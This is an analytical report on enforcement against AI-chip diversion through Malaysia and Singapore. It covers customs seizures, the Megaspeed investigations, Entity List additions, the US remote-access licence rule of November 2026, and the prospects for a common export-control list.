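Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025 into US allegations that traders were illicitly buying AI chips and diverting them through Malaysia. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, described the investigation publicly in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Police are examining whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as fronts.

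MITI leads the work through a committee under the Strategic Trade Act. The central bank, tax authority, communications regulator, customs and police also take part. The central bank and tax authority could be especially useful, because payments can reveal the real buyer when shipping documents do not.

Saifuddin called the investigation very complex and announced no charges. The timing also complicates any prosecution, because police opened the inquiry three months before the directive, when MITI did not yet treat the servers as controlled goods. For shipments before the directive, prosecutors would have to rely on the general catch-all control, which requires a link to weapons, or on other offences such as false customs declarations.

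In 2025, Malaysia separately investigated reports that a Chinese company was using servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia to develop AI. It found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That finding is weak evidence about smuggling, because a Chinese company can use servers inside Malaysia without exporting any chips.

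In November 2026 the government began another review. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that local authorities would check whether chips brought into or routed through Malaysia had left again, and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The permit rule was 16 months old by then, so MITI could have answered much of that question from its files if it had kept complete records.

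### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

The clearest evidence of enforcement comes from the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, where goods can wait for an onward flight without entering the Malaysian market. On 5 June 2026, customs officers there found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth RM52.9 million. The shipper had declared them as computer components in transit through Malaysia to another Asian country.

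Officers found 30 more servers in the same zone on 15 October. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives their value as RM49.5 million, or about US$12.2 million at the exchange rate in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another and had been declared as electronic components. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, would not name either country. Officials suspect smuggling, but they have not said publicly that the servers were going to China.

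Customs suspects that one syndicate was behind both the June and October shipments and links it to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. Those two shipments add up to RM102.4 million, so the other cases probably involved much smaller quantities.

In both cases, a Malaysian company had handled the shipment, and customs called it in to assist the investigation. Customs announced no charges when it reported the seizures. MITI has not published how many permits it has issued or refused, so it is hard to tell whether legitimate traders are applying for permits, avoiding Malaysia or ignoring the rule.

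The seizures show that officers can recognise AI servers under a false description and that the rule covers goods in transit. If each server held the usual eight chips, customs stopped about 800 chips in the two shipments. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 466,000 physical chips in Epoch AI's estimate for all routes, though the periods differ and Malaysia's share is unknown.

### The request for importers' names

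On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into the country. The request also covers data-centre operators that import the chips, according to The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new US rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. Johari asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

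The complaint is partly fair. Nvidia and the server makers know whom they sold to, and BIS will learn more from the licences that most Malaysian buyers now need. Malaysian customs receives import declarations, but the standard international codes for computers do not distinguish a server with Nvidia's best chips from an ordinary one.

Malaysia could collect much of the information itself. It has approved 117 data-centre projects and could ask each operator which chips it holds and who uses them. It could also require importers to get a licence, or just to declare the chip model. If it does none of this, it will depend on foreign companies and officials for basic facts about its own market.

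An American list would also have gaps. BIS did not require licences for most earlier sales to Malaysia, so it may not have complete records of chips already there. Suppliers know the first buyer but may not know about a resale. The names on the list would give Malaysian inspectors a place to start, but the inspectors would still have to count the servers and check the chips inside.

### What Malaysia wants to protect

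Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of all approved investment in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, compared with RM1.25 billion, or 0.4%, in 2021, according to Teoh. Bankers told Teoh that about half of financing deals for new projects had stalled in November as lenders waited for clarity from Washington. The News International puts Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States at RM233 billion.

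Malaysia needs American chips and American customers, so it must avoid a reputation as a smuggling route. But it also earns money from Chinese companies, and rules that drive them away could leave data centres empty. An import licence or a duty to name end users would make diversion harder but could also discourage legitimate customers. That risk may explain why the government began by regulating exports.

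Malaysia's ministers have generally preferred multilateral export controls to unilateral ones. In February 2025, then trade minister Tengku Zafrul Aziz denied that smugglers were sending chips through Malaysia to China and committed the country to multilateral export controls (Rashid, *Malaysia Committed To Export Controls, Denies AI Chip Smuggling Claims To China*). A month later, he announced a task force on data centres and acknowledged pressure from the United States. "Enforcement might sound easy, but it's not," he said (The Star, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*, 2025).

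The directive moved Malaysia closer to the American position without fully adopting it. MITI advised companies to comply with the international obligations that apply to them to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party. In November 2026 Johari similarly said that data centres wanting US chips must follow US rules, and asked Washington to explain how the new licences would affect services to third parties (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

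Malaysia also promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls in the trade agreement the two countries signed in October 2025. That promise does not by itself add chips to the Strategic Items List or give customs officers new powers. On 1 December 2026, the day Johari asked for the names, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there.

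## What did the Megaspeed investigation show about enforcement without a common list?

Megaspeed International is a cloud computing company in Singapore with a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. It reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). The United States, Singapore and Malaysia are all examining whether some of those chips ended up in China, so the case is the best available test of how well the three governments work together. None of them has announced charges against the company.

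One kind of public allegation is that servers were sent on from Malaysia to China. The other, described in Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026), is that Megaspeed supplied data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers. US rules generally allowed that kind of rental until November 2026, so it was not necessarily illegal. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Megaspeed called its business "legitimate and lawful" on 15 November 2026.

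Publicity about the case led governments to disclose details of investigations that they would normally have kept confidential.

### Two investigations of one company

Two official accounts cover most of the history: the Ministry of Home Affairs statement of 12 November 2026, and a joint statement from the US Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department four days later.

| Date | Event | Whose account |
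|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed | US |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin investigating several companies, including Megaspeed | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS carries out an end-use check at Megaspeed; Singapore police interview Alice Huang and impound her passport | Both, with the date and the passport from Singapore |
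| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | US |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asks US authorities for help in getting Supermicro to cooperate | Singapore |
| From September 2025 | Singapore police repeat the request to the Justice Department and the FBI | Singapore |
| February 2026 | Police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations, and she leaves Singapore | Singapore |

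Singapore says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed at the June check. By then it had been investigating the company for about four months without knowing that the Commerce Department was doing the same.

The two governments also describe the check differently. The US departments present it as an operation BIS agents carried out with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore calls it a voluntary check by BIS and says its police interviewed Alice Huang that day as part of their own investigation. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Neither government has published what the inspectors found.

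Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Inspectors in Singapore could read documents and question the chief executive, but they would have needed access to sites in Malaysia to count the servers.

Singapore's police investigated whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia to somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. Police gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

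That decision did not clear the company. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

### The dispute over Supermicro's records

To prove fraud in a server purchase, Singapore's prosecutors need to show what the buyer told the supplier. Police wanted information about Supermicro for this investigation, but the Ministry of Home Affairs says the company gave "limited cooperation". Police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which runs Singapore's prosecutions, raised the problem with US authorities two weeks after the June check. The ministry says Singapore has received little help since, despite repeated requests.

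The US departments do not mention Supermicro in their joint statement. Garekar reports that when The Straits Times asked about Singapore's complaint, the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of charges against Supermicro's co-founder and two others, and declined to add anything. The FBI did not respond.

The Justice Department's answer suggests an explanation. US prosecutors were presumably preparing that case while Singapore was asking for help, and prosecutors often avoid sharing evidence before an indictment. This might explain the lack of help until the charges became public in March 2026. It is a weaker reason for withholding information after that, and the department has not given this explanation.

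The Ministry of Home Affairs does not attribute the outcome for Alice Huang to the missing information, though the link is plausible. However, Singapore has charged other buyers with lying to Supermicro. In those cases, either Supermicro provided more information or police found the evidence elsewhere, perhaps in the documents they seized in the February 2025 raids.

A common list would not have settled this dispute. Singapore was asking for help investigating suspected lies told in purchases from an American company, and fraud is a crime in both countries. Its police believed the evidence they lacked was in the United States.

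### Did the US inquiry stall?

The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that the Commerce Department's work on Megaspeed had stopped suddenly, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The newspaper relied on unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's summary, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The officials said Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request.

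Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials influenced the investigation, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

In both versions, the Justice Department took over the case, which is normal in a criminal case because BIS cannot prosecute. Neither version establishes whether the work continued without a break. The US departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they gave no date for the handover and did not address the alleged contact from Nvidia's lawyer. The halt at Commerce may have done little harm if Justice Department agents were already working on the case that summer, but it may have done a lot if no one worked on it for months, because servers are easy to move.

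The US investigators also had legal advantages that Singapore's police lacked. US law covered the chips wherever they went, and the investigators could ask Nvidia directly for its sales records. About two years after the investigation began, no charges are public. The departments say that overall, under the Trump administration, they have charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations. That is more than the twelve people in four cases identifiable from Epoch AI's table.

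### Malaysia and Speedmatrix

On 13 November 2026, MITI said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips it brought into Malaysia. MITI added that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysiakini noted that MITI did not say what it had not cleared them of.

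MITI referred to chips brought into Malaysia "if any", so it did not confirm that Speedmatrix had imported chips. By March 2025, twenty months earlier, Singapore had already asked Malaysia for information about server shipments. Malaysia's permit rule dates only from July 2025 and does not cover imports, so MITI has no permit files for earlier shipments. Officials have to reconstruct those shipments from customs declarations and company records.

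### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November 2026, before these investigations had finished, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. Three are in Singapore (Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata). BIS lists three under Malaysia (Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International) and one under Thailand (Megaspeed (Thailand)).

According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were diverting advanced chips or servers, or would do so. BIS did not say that any of them had diverted anything. Suppliers now need a licence to send the companies any item covered by US export regulations, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

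The listing probably had little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips, since Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier. It matters more for purchases from resellers, and for spare parts and software. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. If so, Apex already needed a licence for advanced chips because of its Chinese parent, and the listing extends that requirement to ordinary US goods.

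Malaysia responded within a day. MITI said the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Although this was advice rather than an order, it shows that Malaysia will sometimes act on an American list without adopting it in law.

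The two governments did not agree on which companies were on the list, though. MITI counted only two of them as Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, has the prefix of an Indonesian limited company. Officials who want to inspect its servers first have to establish which country they are in.

### The licence rule of November 2026

A week before the listings, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026 and added two licence requirements for the advanced AI chips that already needed a licence for China and for servers that contain them.

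- Exporters need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions.
- Exporters need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

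Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant amount as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is a small fraction of a large AI data centre. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one. BIS reviews these applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

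The data-centre requirement also applies to chips already abroad. An operator that bought its servers for local customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Operators already renting to Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal can be contested, so the rule may not settle disputes over past deals.

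This rule covers the rental business, which Malaysia's permit system does not. But it depends on knowing who the customer is, and a Chinese company could hide this by renting through an intermediary. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to check their customers' ownership, including indirect ownership, but US officials will often need foreign help to verify the answers.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Possible penalties include import restrictions and tougher licensing. Singapore and Malaysia therefore have a reason to help enforce the rule even though they had no vote on it.

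### The offer of checks in Singapore

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded by offering to help the United States check companies in Singapore, as the government had done at Megaspeed. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler on 17 November, and the two sides agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology, according to Tham.

A week later the prime minister described a broader plan. He said Singapore was working with Washington on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to the Straits Times article *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). He also said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming". The governments have not published details of the mechanism.

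The plan would let US officials see more without requiring Singapore to enforce US export controls. It could work well for data centres in Singapore, where inspectors can visit the building and compare serial numbers with sales records. But most Nvidia chips invoiced in Singapore never enter the country, and the servers in the Megaspeed investigation went to Malaysia. To check those servers, US inspectors would need a similar arrangement with Malaysia, and Singapore's police would need to receive information too.

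### What a common list could have changed

If all three countries had listed the chips before the servers moved, exporting them from Singapore to Malaysia without a permit would have been an offence in Singapore, whatever the buyer had told Supermicro. Sending them on from Malaysia without a permit would have been an offence there too, with no need to prove a link to weapons. Listing the chips would also have given customs officers a reason to inspect the shipments.

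Permit applications would also have produced records. MITI could have compared Speedmatrix's permits with its customs declarations in 2025, instead of publicly starting to look into the company's exports in November 2026. This would probably have been the biggest benefit of a list in the Megaspeed case.

But Megaspeed might have applied for permits. A shipment from a Singapore cloud company to its Malaysian subsidiary looks legitimate, and officials could well have approved it. If someone later sent the servers to China under a false description, the permit would show their last declared owner but not their location. Investigators would still need inspections, payment records and the supplier's files.

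A common list could make those files easier to request. Governments often extradite a suspect or hand over evidence only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and a common list would meet that condition for export offences. But the list would not make the Justice Department share material from its own criminal investigation or make a supplier cooperate.

A list of goods would not cover remote computing either. If Megaspeed's Chinese customers only rented chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, nobody exported a listed item to China. Singapore and Malaysia would need a separate law on computing services to control such rentals.

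### Consensus, sovereignty and trade

Both governments' policies allow for a common list. Singapore's export law already follows multilateral lists, and Malaysian ministers have said they prefer multilateral controls to unilateral ones. Russia could veto adding AI chips to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, but if they were added, Singapore could copy the entry as it has copied others, without appearing to carry out American policy.

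A smaller coalition would avoid that veto. In November, Teo said that a "coalition of the willing" that can agree on something should take it as far as possible. She was talking about AI safety and cited a joint call by Singapore, Norway and Finland on matters such as incident reporting (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Applying the idea to chips is harder because smugglers can move to a country outside the group, and China is more likely to treat a list agreed by three governments as taking Washington's side than one agreed by 42.

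Singapore's sovereignty objection also has a practical side. Washington has changed its chip rules several times since the start of 2025. Partners in a common list would have to either copy each change, which would leave the decisions to Washington, or negotiate each one and let the list fall out of date.

Current US policy would be particularly awkward for Singapore to adopt, because BIS is more lenient towards H200 shipments to China from the United States than from Singapore. A Singaporean minister who wrote that policy into local law would shut local traders out of a market where American exporters could still apply to sell.

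Before 19 November, Malaysia and Singapore could avoid some of the burden of export controls by not adopting them. Now most of their chip buyers need American licences anyway, so national controls would add less to that burden. Washington could offer easier licensing in exchange for controls that Singapore and Malaysia enforce themselves, which would give Singapore some of the "trusted access" it wants. Malaysia would have more to lose if the deal also covered rentals, because its data centres have many Chinese customers.
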